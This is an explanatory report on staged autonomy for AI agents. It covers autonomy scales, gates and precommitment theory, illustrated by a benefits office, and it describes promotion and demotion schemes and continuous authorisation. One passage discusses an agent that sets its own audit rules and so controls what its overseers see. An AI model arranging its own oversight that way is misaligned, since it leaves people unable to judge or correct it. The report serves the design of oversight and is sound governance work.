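# Staged autonomy and precommitment for AI systems whose role expands over time

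## What does it mean for an AI system's role to expand in stages?

Staged autonomy is the practice of giving an AI system a small job under close supervision and enlarging that job in defined stages as people learn how the system performs. Each stage is a level of authority with its own permissions and oversight, and a gate is the condition the system must meet before it moves to the next stage. Precommitment means that the people in charge set the gates and limits before they know how well the system will do, because they expect to choose badly or under pressure later.

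Most of the systems this report covers are AI agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no agreed definition of an agent. OpenAI emphasizes doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes language models that direct their own working steps and use of tools. For most purposes, the looser definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is enough. It defines an agent as software that contains one or more AI models, operates in some environment and takes actions there. Agents act through tools, such as a web browser or a connection to a database.

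### What grows when a role grows

Capability is what a system can do, authority is what it is allowed to do in a given deployment, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving or checking each step. For example, an AI agent in a public benefits office might be able to judge a housing claim as well as an experienced caseworker but be allowed only to write drafts, so its capability is high and its authority is low. If the office later lets the agent issue decisions but has a caseworker approve each one, its authority has grown but its autonomy has barely increased.

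Employers routinely separate capability from permission. An employee may know how to do something and still need a manager's approval first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to justify a scheme written for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-point scale, and the rating sets an upper bound on the level of permission it can receive. They then consider the likely harm, whether anyone could undo the agent's actions and who would answer for a mistake, and choose a level at or below that bound. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a finer distinction, under which an agent may have permission to take part in an action but not to carry it out independently.

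An agent's range of tools and its level of supervision can also vary independently. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs unsupervised in the background all day, has very little reach and a great deal of autonomy. Feng and colleagues contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user. Safin and Balta (2026) add in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on a supervisor's approval. A draft note in a case file is easy to withdraw, but reversing a completed filing may take a formal appeal, whoever approved it.

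A role can grow in several ways, and one can change without the others. An AI agent that handles benefits claims, for example, could take on new tasks, such as asking claimants for missing documents. It could gain a permission, such as writing to the payment system. The stakes of its work could rise from a travel refund to a family's rent. It could handle more cases because a second district adopts it, even if its permissions stay the same. People could also check its work less often.

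Safin and Balta describe a real case of that last kind. A public-sector organisation used an agent to sort incoming post, summarise each item and email it to the responsible unit. In one design, a member of staff approved every email before it went out. As the sorting became more accurate, the expected number of misdirected items fell below the level that seemed to justify checking everything, and the organisation left the approval step out of the version it put into use. Staff now see only the items for which the software's confidence score is low. The agent's role grew even though its task and tools stayed the same. Safin and Balta give neither the error rate nor the threshold, so an outsider cannot judge whether dropping the approval step was justified.

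### Five roles for the user

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC) (2026)* traces scales of autonomy back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, publishes a well-known successor for driving, with six levels from no automation to full automation.

Feng and colleagues based their scale on what the user does. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they varied only the user's role and kept the agent, tools, computer, and request the same. The request was for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The table lists their five versions alongside the public-office examples that Safin and Balta give for the same roles.

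| User's role | How the agent handles the research request | Example from a public office |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on demand. | An official asks about a policy; the agent finds and summarises the rules. |
| Collaborator | User and agent share out the tasks; the user can edit the plan or take over at any time. | The agent drafts a permit assessment; an official edits it and assigns further checks. |
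| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences along the way. | The agent outlines a review and asks which statutes should come first. |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs a signature. | The agent completes a case file and waits for sign-off before it writes to the record. |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off. | Compliance checks run from end to end; a supervisor looks at flagged exceptions. |

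A very capable agent could be placed in any of these rows. For the approver's row, Feng and colleagues worry that users who approve actions all day will stop reading them, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are serious enough to need approval. Definitions of the observer's row differ: in the original scale an observer has only an emergency switch, while Safin and Balta's supervisor can intervene in the work. Two organisations could both report that their staff "observe" an agent but give those staff quite different powers, so a usable definition of a stage has to specify those powers.

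Feng and colleagues also sketch a test for finding an agent's level, which an outside body could use to certify the highest level at which an agent may run. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user starts approving and rejecting its actions, then advises it, then does more, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This is in tension with the rest of their argument, because the test measures capability, and an office could know exactly how little help an agent needs and still have good reasons to grant it less freedom.

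### A benefits office in four stages

Suppose the benefits office decides to enlarge its agent's role step by step. A plausible plan has four stages:

1. The agent reads each claim and drafts a decision. A caseworker studies the file, makes the decision and signs it.
2. The agent decides small claims. A caseworker approves or rejects each decision before it takes effect, and large claims stay with the caseworkers.
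3. The agent decides small claims alone. Auditors check a sample of its decisions afterwards and correct the errors they find.
4. The agent sets the audit rules, including how many decisions the auditors see and how it picks them.

Moving from stage 1 to stage 2 changes the default, even though a caseworker still sees every claim. At stage 1 a claimant gets no decision until a caseworker makes one, whereas at stage 2 the decision already exists and the caseworker needs a reason to object to it.

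At stage 3, a mistake reaches the claimant before any official has looked at it. A tenant whom the agent wrongly refuses may go without rent money until an audit or an appeal catches the error, and a sample audit is designed to check only some cases, so it will miss most of them. The office now relies on the sample to infer how the agent handled the rest, instead of inspecting each decision.

Stage 4 differs in kind from the earlier stages, and the scales don't capture this well. The agent handles claims as before, and the staff are still observers in Feng and colleagues' sense, but the agent now controls what they see. Even at the highest permitted level in Zheng and colleagues' scheme, people set policies and boundaries before the agent starts work, and stage 4 gives part of that job to the agent. It also affects the evidence for any later decision about the agent's role, since the office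 would judge the agent's record from audits the agent had arranged.

### Do levels hide the change?

Engin (2025, revised March 2026) argues in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* that authority usually passes from people to machines gradually, so dividing an AI system's role into discrete steps can miss the change. Engin instead uses three continuous dimensions: who decides, how much human involvement the process needs, and who answers for the outcome. Organisations move along these dimensions at different speeds. Many financial firms, for example, let fraud-detection software run with little intervention but tightly limit what it may decide. Organisations can also move backwards. Several large platforms handed most content moderation to AI, then restored human oversight because wrongful removals had damaged trust.

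The objection is persuasive for the benefits office. If claims double at stage 2 but the number of caseworkers stays the same, caseworkers can give each approval only half as much attention, and the office can still truthfully report that it is at stage 2.

Engin still accepts that categories give clarity in practice, and the framework keeps thresholds, points at which a change of degree calls for a different kind of oversight. A tax authority crosses one when it stops reviewing all of an algorithm's determinations and begins to audit samples, which is nearly the same as the move from stage 2 to stage 3. A system crosses another when its routine work, taken together, starts to shape an organisation's priorities. An agent that picks the cases for audit has arguably done so, because its choices affect which problems the office knows about. Engin also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested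 the framework by following real deployments over time, and that authority, autonomy and accountability have no simple measures.

That last admission matters for rule-making because an office cannot enforce a limit on something it cannot measure. Zheng and colleagues defend a short scale on similar practical grounds. Lawyers and risk staff have to apply it alongside engineers, and they may apply a complicated scale inconsistently or ignore it.

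In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven laws, guidelines and policy frameworks and conclude that autonomy is not a matter of degree. In their view, the real change happens when a model that produces a single output is built into a loop in which it acts through tools, reads the result and acts again. They warn that a rule defining agents as "Level 4 or 5" systems would exempt Level 3 systems that already run such loops.

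This is a fair account of when software becomes an agent, but it is less helpful for distinguishing the stages that follow. The benefits agent could run the same loop at stages 2 and 3, and the difference that matters to a claimant is whether a caseworker must approve a decision before it takes effect. Osmond and Jego are still right to look at software permissions and the code around the model, because these determine whether that approval is really necessary. A stage that exists only in a policy document may not match what the software allows.

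In chemistry, *Molecular LLM Agents (2026)* recommends a compromise, which is to report a level together with continuous measures. One of these is the rate of mandatory human intervention, defined as the number of points at which a person must step in divided by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. Such measures can show differences between two systems on the same level. The rate would fall if an office quietly dropped some approvals at stage 2, but it would not change if people rushed the remaining ones, because a glance and an hour's study both count as one intervention.

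Levels work better than continuous measures for binding anyone to a promise, because other people need to be able to see when someone crosses a line. But an office that checks only whether the line has been crossed will learn nothing about what happens on either side of it, so the continuous measures are worth keeping as well.

### Ulysses and the rope

The standard example of precommitment is Ulysses at the mast. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, and Ulysses wants to hear it and survive. In LibreTexts' *Book XII*, the goddess Circe tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax and have the men tie him to the mast, then tie him more tightly if he begs for release. In Homer's *The Odyssey*, the crew add more cords when he begs, row on, and untie him once the song is out of earshot. The people with the power to release Ulysses could not hear the song, and the binding was temporary.

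*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) sets out the political theorist Jon Elster's definition of precommitment, in which a person acts now to reduce the options they will have later, and doing so is easier than making the right choice unaided when the time comes. Verbeek thinks this definition is too narrow. A decision can also bind without removing options, because a sensible person does not reconsider a settled plan unless new information turns up. Most written policies are commitments of this weaker kind. If the benefits office promises never to go beyond stage 3, the managers who made the promise can withdraw it unless someone else has the power to stop them.

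In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to keep him bound or the one who later begs to be released. Verbeek's example of Mark shows why this is harder than the story makes it seem. Mark is eleven, finds girls repellent, and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. He would be foolish to bind his older self to avoid girls, because what is good for him will have changed and he has no reason to think the older Mark will judge badly. Binding oneself makes sense only for someone with reason to distrust their later judgment more than their present one.

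A manager who wants to waive a gate three years from now might be giving in to the kind of pressure the office wrote the rule to guard against, such as a backlog of claims and a shrinking budget. Or the manager might have three years of evidence that nobody had when the office wrote the rule. The manager would make the same request in either case, probably in the same words.

The alternative to a fixed rule is discretion, which leaves each choice to whoever is in charge at the time. Rules that try to keep some of discretion's flexibility tend to constrain people too little. If the office writes that the agent may move to stage 3 "when it has proved reliable", the wording will fit almost any future system, and a manager under pressure can declare the condition met. If it instead requires a caseworker to approve every decision permanently, it has set a ceiling, a limit that no record of good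 performance lifts. That rule is binding, but it would still apply if a later agent made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers who check it. Claimants would then wait longer for decisions that the checking had made worse.

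## Why bind future decisions in advance, and what does it cost?

The best plan today may no longer be the best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nobody has learned anything new. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain it with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, and if people believed it would never pay for flood protection, they would stay away. But once the houses are standing, building dams and levees is the government's best option, and everyone can foresee this. So people build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees.

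Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented something useful, society gains most by letting everyone copy it immediately, but if the government always allowed this, people would soon invent less.

The algebra behind both examples is short. Suppose a government chooses policy π₁ in the first period and π₂ in the second, the public responds with x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well things turn out. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given and picks the policy at which

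∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that fixes the whole plan at the start adds one more term to the left-hand side:

∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The extra term is the later policy's effect on people's earlier decisions, which depend on what they expect that policy to be. By the second period x₁ is fixed, so a government that decides afresh leaves the term out. The two choices are the same only when the term is zero.

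The benefits office could fall into this trap. Suppose it plans to have caseworkers approve every decision until its AI agent passes an audit. District managers who expect the office to drop this rule once a backlog builds up have little reason to hire and train caseworkers. When the backlog comes, there are too few caseworkers to clear it, and letting the agent decide small claims alone has become the sensible choice. Kydland and Prescott stress that shortsightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker takes the entire future into account. Teaching the office's leaders to think further ahead would not help, because the district managers have to believe that the rule will hold.

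For that reason Kydland and Prescott favour simple rules that the public understands, so that deviations are obvious. They also suggest making rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass new economic rules that take effect only after two years. Such a delay would stop a manager from rewriting a gate to clear this month's backlog. It would also leave a bad gate in place for two years, which is a long time if the office replaces the model behind its agent every few months.

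### Binding oneself and binding others

*Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of Jon Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound*, separates people's reasons for precommitment from the devices they use. People may bind themselves to protect against passion, a change in their preferences, or time inconsistency. They can do this by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or keeping themselves from knowing that it exists.

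The best way to bind a future decision depends on the reason for binding it. A waiting period works well against a manager's panic after a bad week, because panic fades. It does much less against a budget cut, which will be just as pressing when the waiting period ends. If the office expects that kind of pressure, it would do better to leave the permission out of the software or attach a penalty to using it.

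Political thinkers have long extended the idea from individuals to states. Elster's chapter on constitutions quotes Spinoza, who compared kings to Ulysses because they tell their judges to apply the law even against the king's own orders. Elster once held a similar view of constitutions, but in the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that changed his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster considers this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He points out that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

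This matters for limits on AI systems because the people who write a limit are rarely the ones who live under it. A director who forbids the benefits agent ever to decide alone may have left by the time the rule starts to cause problems. The burden then falls on the director's successors and on claimants who wait longer for their money, none of whom agreed to the limit. A director who binds a successor is claiming to judge better than the successor will, and needs some authority for that. Sometimes that authority exists, as when a legislature binds an office to protect claimants who have no say in how it runs. People who bind only themselves can usually undo the commitment, as AI companies have done with some of their own promises.

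### One promotion, decided four ways

A small example shows the benefits and drawbacks of binding. Suppose expanding the agent's role brings a benefit of 10 now, from shorter queues, and a later harm of 4 if the expansion is safe or 12 if it is unsafe. Expanding is therefore worth 6 if it is safe and −2 if it is unsafe.

The manager in charge, unlike Kydland and Prescott's policymaker, is shortsighted and counts later harm at only 0.7 of its true size. The manager values an unsafe expansion at 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 and a safe one at 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 7.2. Both values are positive, so the manager always expands, even when a report shows that the agent is unsafe.

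Let q be the probability that the expansion is safe. The office can leave the choice to the manager, ban expansion, or set a gate. The gate lets through every safe case and lets through unsafe ones with probability e, which is zero for a perfect gate.

| Policy | Expected value | q = 0.2 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 6q − 2(1 − q) | −0.4 | 4.4 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect gate | 6q | 1.2 | 4.8 |
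| Imperfect gate, e = 0.5 | 6q − 2(1 − q)e | 0.4 | 4.6 |

At q = 0.2, the perfect gate is worth the most and discretion the least. The imperfect gate is worth 1.2 − 1.6e, where e is the share of unsafe cases it passes, so it beats the ban when e is below 0.75. At e = 0.9 it is worth −0.24, and the office would do better to ban the expansion. Once q rises above 0.25, the ban is the worst of the four options, because even a manager who always expands does more good than harm.

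Discretion never beats the gate in this table, but only because the gate takes no resources to run and never stops a safe agent. Real tests take resources and sometimes stop safe agents. Suppose a gate catches every unsafe case but also wrongly stops one safe case in ten. At q = 0.8 it is worth 4.32, slightly less than leaving the decision to the manager. At q = 0.2 it is worth 1.08, far more than any other option except the perfect gate. A test can therefore be worth running on an unproven agent even if it isn't worth running on a well-understood one.

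The example also shows how much testing is worth to the office. Compared with the better of a ban and discretion, a perfect gate adds 1.2 at q = 0.2 and 0.4 at q = 0.8. The gain peaks at 1.5 when q is 0.25, where expanding and not expanding would be equally good on average without the gate.

In practice the office has to estimate q, and a manager who wants to expand will easily believe that it is high. *Precommitments*, an undated forum post, describes the same weakness using two diners who both object to factory farming. Mary judges each meal on its merits, which means finding out who supplied the meat and whether her order will affect what the restaurant buys next. She rarely gets good answers, and every exception makes the next one easier. Jane eats no animal products. She turns down some harmless meals, but she needs to know only what is on the plate. The story illustrates, but does not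 prove, a problem that the table leaves out. Judging case by case requires information, and the person who gathers it often has a stake in the answer.

### How much freedom to leave

A promotion can be partial. The office could, for example, let the manager choose the largest claim the agent may decide alone, within a range the office sets. Economists call this the delegation problem. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) traces its formal study to Bengt Holmström's work of 1977 and 1984. In the standard version, one party sets the limits, and another makes the choice, knowing more about the circumstances but always wanting to go somewhat too far. The party setting the limits cannot correct this with bonuses or fines and can decide only which options to allow.

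In Holmström's simplest case, the right amount of authority for the agent is s, a number between 0 and 1 that only the manager knows, with every value equally likely. The manager prefers s + b, where b is the bias, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the authority granted and the amount it prefers. The best rule lets the manager choose freely up to a cap of 1 − b. With a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8. When s is below 0.6, the manager grants 0.2 too much, and the office accepts this because the choice still varies with s. When s is higher, the manager chooses the cap, which equals the average value of s in those cases. The cap falls as the bias grows, and at a bias of 0.5 it binds every time, so the manager has no freedom left.

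Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked when a plain limit like this is the best of all possible rules, including complicated ones. They studied a saver who is tempted to spend. When planning, the saver values spending c first and k later at θU(c) + W(k), where θ is how urgent the earlier need turns out to be. When the time to spend comes, the saver instead maximizes θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1. The manager who counts later harm at 0.7 has the same bias, with β = 0.7. Only the saver learns θ, so no outsider can check whether a need is real.

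They found that the rule should give everyone above a certain level of urgency the same option. At the very top, the tempted saver wants to spend more than even the most urgent need would justify, so flexibility has no benefit. When the cut-off θₚ falls inside the range of possible needs, it satisfies θₚ/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ], where the right-hand side is the average urgency among the savers whom the limit restrains. Stronger temptation lowers the cut-off and tightens the limit.

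For the saver, this means a required minimum of savings. Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to caps on government spending, which are closer to a limit on an AI system's authority. A simple limit is optimal when (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the cut-off, where f is the density of needs and F the share of needs below θ. Roughly, this means that very urgent needs must not become rare too abruptly. Many common distributions meet this condition, and nearly all do when temptation is mild. When the condition fails, the office can do better than a simple cap, for instance by also removing some options in the middle of the range.

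In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of these results. They showed that the best rule may include deliberate waste even when there are only two possible levels of need, and that the waste can fall on the people with the most urgent needs. Some red tape can therefore be useful. A tedious application for extra authority, for example, may deter managers with weak cases, which makes it useful even if nobody learns anything from reading it.

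These results apply to AI systems only to the extent that their assumptions hold there. They assume that the manager has private knowledge. If the office could verify the circumstances itself, it would write them into the rule and would not need to leave the manager any freedom. They also assume that the office knows how biased the manager is, because it needs to know this to set the cap.

The model's most awkward assumption is that needs have an upper bound. In a footnote, Amador and colleagues consider a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are rare but always possible. If its tail is heavy enough, with an exponent below about 3.3 when β is 0.7, full freedom is best. Anyone who thinks a more autonomous AI system might bring enormous benefits could use this result to argue against ceilings. The argument is serious but one-sided, because the only uncertainty in the model is about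 the value of acting now. Equally heavy-tailed harms would be a reason to keep ceilings.

Halac and Yared add an escape clause. The manager may choose anything up to the cap, or ask for an audit and receive whatever level the facts justify. If audits are cheap enough, this is the best possible rule, and it never involves auditing everyone. Audits improve decisions above the cap and deter managers with ordinary needs from claiming an emergency. Until 2010, the escape clause in Germany's limit on government borrowing allowed exceptions for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could fit most recessions. The later version allows them for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and it requires parliament to approve both the exception and a plan for paying down the excess.

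When audits are more expensive, the best rule may be to audit only mid-sized requests and approve some larger ones without an audit. That works only if the office can commit in advance to outcomes that will look wasteful afterwards. If it can't, a cap with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile at all. Halac and Yared assume, though, that an audit is always accurate. An audit of an AI agent might pass an unsafe one, in which case the escape clause is no better than the imperfect gate in the table.

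### Giving the decision to someone else

The office could also keep the rule and change who decides. This idea comes from Kydland and Prescott's main example, inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government is therefore always tempted to create a little more inflation than it announced. People learn to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

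Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. The public knows that such a banker will resist the temptation to inflate. The drawback is a worse response to large economic shocks, when society would accept more inflation to protect jobs than the banker would. Rogoff concluded that the banker's extra weight on inflation should be large but finite.

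In the office's example, the weight a reviewer gives later harm has an upper limit as well as a lower one. A reviewer who multiplies later harm by w refuses an unsafe expansion if 12w is more than 10, so w must be above 0.83. The same reviewer approves a safe expansion if 4w is less than 10, so w must also be below 2.5. A reviewer within this range who can tell the two cases apart does as well as the perfect gate. A reviewer with a weight above 2.5 refuses everything, which is in effect a ban. The range is wide because the two harms, 12 and 4, are so different. If they were 11 and 9, w would have to be between about 0.91 and 1.11, and an office that picked a reviewer for their caution could easily choose one whose weight is too high.

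*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes changing the banker's target instead. If unemployment does not carry over from one year to the next, a bank with ordinary priorities but a suitably low inflation target can match the best possible rule. It then does better than Rogoff's banker because it avoids unnecessary swings in employment. The office could do something roughly equivalent by charging the manager's budget a fixed 3 for every expansion. An unsafe expansion would then look worth −1.4 to the manager instead of 1.6, while a safe one would still look worth 4.2, so the manager would still make the decision but would choose only safe expansions.

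Neither approach helps much if whoever appointed the reviewer can dismiss them after an unwelcome refusal, or if whoever set the charge can waive it. This is the main argument for giving such decisions to an independent body.

### Waiting before a step nobody can take back

So far the office has had to decide at once. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that being able to wait changes the calculation when a step is irreversible. They had in mind projects such as damming a wild valley. If people may later learn that the valley is worth more than they thought, keeping it intact has a value of its own, which building the dam destroys. This is true even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

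Suppose the office thinks the expansion is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Expanding now has an expected value of 6 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it. But if the office will know next year whether the agent is safe, it can wait and expand only if it is, which has an expected value of 6 × 0.5 = 3. Waiting is better unless a year's delay reduces that value by more than 1. If the office could undo the expansion easily and without lasting harm, waiting would lose most of this advantage, because the office could expand now and reverse the decision if the agent proved unsafe.

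The argument for waiting holds only if the office learns more about the agent in the meantime. If the office can find out how the agent behaves alone only by leaving it alone, another year of supervision may reveal very little, so waiting would have drawbacks and little benefit.

### Learning before the margin runs out

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies this problem for automatic controllers, the software that runs machines. It defines commitment as the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if a pessimistic guess about the machine were true. "Precommitment information" is the evidence a controller can gather before that action. "Precommitment" here means "before commitment", not binding oneself in advance as Ulysses did.

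The main example is a device that can absorb only so much heat. Its safety margin d changes from one round to the next according to

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − θuₜ².

Here u is how hard the controller drives the device, and θ is how worn the device is. A healthy device has θ = 0 and never loses margin. A worn device loses some margin every round, and the margin must not fall below zero. Driving the device harder earns more reward. The controller cannot see θ directly, but after each round it receives a reading of θu with random error of standard deviation σ.

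The controller can only find out whether the device is worn by driving it, and driving a worn device uses up its margin. Testing more gently doesn't help, because halving u cuts both the wear and the evidence to a quarter. However long it tests, the controller can therefore gather total evidence of at most θd₀/(2σ²) before it exceeds what a worn device could stand, where d₀ is the starting margin and θ is the worn device's value.

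The evidence the controller needs grows with time. To keep the chance of an accident over T rounds below 1/T², it needs roughly 2 log T units of evidence. For a worn device that can withstand ten rounds at full power (d₀ = 10, θ = 1, σ = 1, with full power at u = 1), 5 units are available, but the controller needs about 9 for a hundred rounds and almost 28 for a million.

Over a million rounds, a controller that knew the device was healthy would earn 1,000,000. One that stays within the worn device's limit can earn only about 3,200. Saligrama's theorem implies that even on a healthy device, a safe controller could exceed that limit in at most about a fifth of its runs. Almost all the benefit of a healthy device is lost because there is no safe way to establish that the device is healthy.

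Much of this depends on how strict the safety requirement is. If the controller were allowed a fixed 1 per cent chance of an accident, it would need only about 4.6 units of evidence, and the theorem would no longer rule out learning in time. Measuring the margin directly and continually could also remove the obstacle.

Saligrama gives a contrasting example in which safe learning works. A controller drives a car towards a wall without knowing how good the brakes are. It starts at a speed that would be safe even with the worst brakes it considers possible. It then brakes as hard as it can and measures the deceleration. The car returns to its starting point, and the controller tries again, slightly faster if the evidence allows. Hard braking is both safe and informative, so every run adds evidence without using anything up. Over many runs, the controller's average loss approaches that of a controller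 that knew the brakes from the start.

An office that wants to expand its agent's role safely should look for stages that resemble the braking test. Shadow mode, in which the agent decides real claims but only the caseworkers' decisions take effect, comes close when the office is testing the agent's judgment. The office can repeat it for as long as it likes, and the agent's mistakes don't affect claimants. A stage in which experienced caseworkers leave because the agent has taken over their work is more like the overheating device, because each month of testing leaves the office less able to take the work back.

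The braking result also holds only if the brakes stay the same between runs. If a supplier replaces the model behind the agent halfway through the trial, the office can no longer simply add the earlier results to the later ones.

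## How does a staged scheme raise and lower an AI system's authority?

An AI agent may be good at one part of a job and poor at another, so some schemes promote and demote it separately for each skill. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives each skill its own state machine, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. In the benefits office, the agent could decide small claims alone while still only drafting letters about overpayments.

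The scheme has four states. In the first, the agent watches people work and produces nothing. In the second, it writes drafts, which a supervisor reviews in full. In the third, its outputs take effect once a person approves them. In the fourth, it acts alone while people handle exceptions. The last three states correspond closely to stages 1 to 3 of the office's plan.

To leave the watching state, the agent needs only a person's permission. Every later promotion has to meet this condition:

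Promote if ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃) and ρ(Wₜ) ≤ a and S(Wₜ) ≥ p and H = 1.

- Wₜ is the latest window, a fixed number of consecutive outputs for one skill, and ρ is the share of those outputs that a person had to correct.
- ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃) means that people corrected less in the latest window than three windows earlier.
- a is the highest correction rate that the office will accept.
- S is the share of outputs whose quality score reaches a set minimum, and p is the share required. This term applies only if the office has a scoring tool that it has validated.
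- H = 1 means that a person has explicitly authorised the promotion and the system has recorded it.

The software automatically moves a skill down when its correction rate rises above a limit d, or when incoming cases look too unlike those the agent has handled before. To move back up, the skill has to meet the whole condition again, with a new authorisation. Making demotion easier than promotion makes sense for the benefits office, because an unjustified promotion can leave a tenant without rent money, while an unnecessary demotion takes up caseworkers' time.

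### One promotion and one demotion

Suppose the agent is at stage 2, where a caseworker approves every small claim. The office receives 100 small claims a week and uses windows of 200 decisions. It sets a at 4 per cent, p at 95 per cent and d at 8 per cent. In four successive windows caseworkers correct 14, 11, 9 and 6 decisions, so the correction rate falls from 7 to 3 per cent. In the latest window 192 of the 200 decisions, or 96 per cent, reach the minimum quality score. The director signs, and the agent moves to stage 3.

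An agent with no corrections can never meet the requirement to improve, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. An agent whose true error rate is low and steady meets it only if the correction rate in its latest window happens to be lower than in the window three earlier. The office could reasonably waive the requirement for an agent whose rate has been far below the limit throughout.

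A low correction rate can also mean that caseworkers have stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known mistakes. If caseworkers caught only 12 of 20 planted mistakes, and real ones were equally hard to spot, a recorded rate of 3 per cent would mean an estimated true rate of 5 per cent, which is over the limit.

At stage 3, auditors check one decision in four after it has taken effect. In April the government changes the rules on rent support, and the agent keeps applying some of the old ones. Eight weeks later the auditors have checked 200 of 800 decisions and corrected 18 of them, or 9 per cent, so the software returns the agent to stage 2 without a meeting, as designed. If the sample was representative, however, about 72 of the 800 decisions were wrong, and about 54 of those had already taken effect without being corrected.

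Weber and Taneja have not tested promotion or demotion, and no skill changed state in their pilot. The pilot tested a different part of the design, which detects drops in quality and switches the agent to another way of producing answers. They used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and had a second AI model score the results. When the topic shifted, the average score fell to 0.930, and switching methods restored it to 0.957. They report no confidence intervals.

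Microsoft has a related scheme in production. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud network, with five levels of autonomy that range from giving advice to refining their own procedures. An agent is promoted only if it meets the thresholds for several measures throughout a minimum period. These measures include how often engineers override the agent and how often the system has to undo its actions. If failures rise in one category of incident, the software demotes the agent for that category alone.

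The agents resolved more than 90 per cent of well-understood faults without human involvement. They took unnecessary action in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and none of these actions affected customers. These results are better evidence than a pilot with a few dozen prompts, but they reflect the whole system, which also checks every plan and reverses failed repairs. Malik does not report the thresholds or compare the results with those of the same agents under fixed permissions, so readers cannot tell how much the promotion rules contributed.

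### Authority that depends on current evidence

The benefits agent's demotion was slow because the office waited for mistakes to accumulate. The office knew in March that the rules would change in April, and it could have acted on that knowledge. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a way to do so. The software recalculates an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes:

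current authority = F(A, X, E, C, P), and never more than A.

A is the ceiling set by the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. E is the evidence that still counts, and C is the set of claims that E supports, such as "this agent decides rent claims reliably". P is the policy that turns supported claims into permissions.

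Evidence counts only if it is valid, meaning authentic and unexpired, and applicable, meaning collected under conditions that match the present ones. The benefits agent's record from before April would remain valid, since the caseworkers did make those checks, but it would no longer apply to rent claims. The agent would drop to stage 2 for those claims on the day the rules changed.

The scheme's main test used a trading agent with a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and in normal markets the policy allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the researcher switched the market to an unfamiliar state, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier authority, even though the agent itself had not changed.

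The trading agent got its authority back without earning it again because the old evidence applied once more, whereas Weber and Taneja would require a new review. Skipping the review is reasonable when conditions have changed and then changed back, but it is a poor choice when the agent lost its authority by making mistakes.

Another test dealt with decisions already in progress. Suppose the benefits agent approves a payment at four o'clock, the payment system queues it overnight, and the office demotes the agent at six. The payment could still go out under authority the agent no longer has. To prevent this, the scheme numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches the current number to every approved action. In the test, the software rejected an order with an old number before it reached the broker. The researcher supplied all the changes by hand, so the tests do not show whether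 the software would detect a real change in time.

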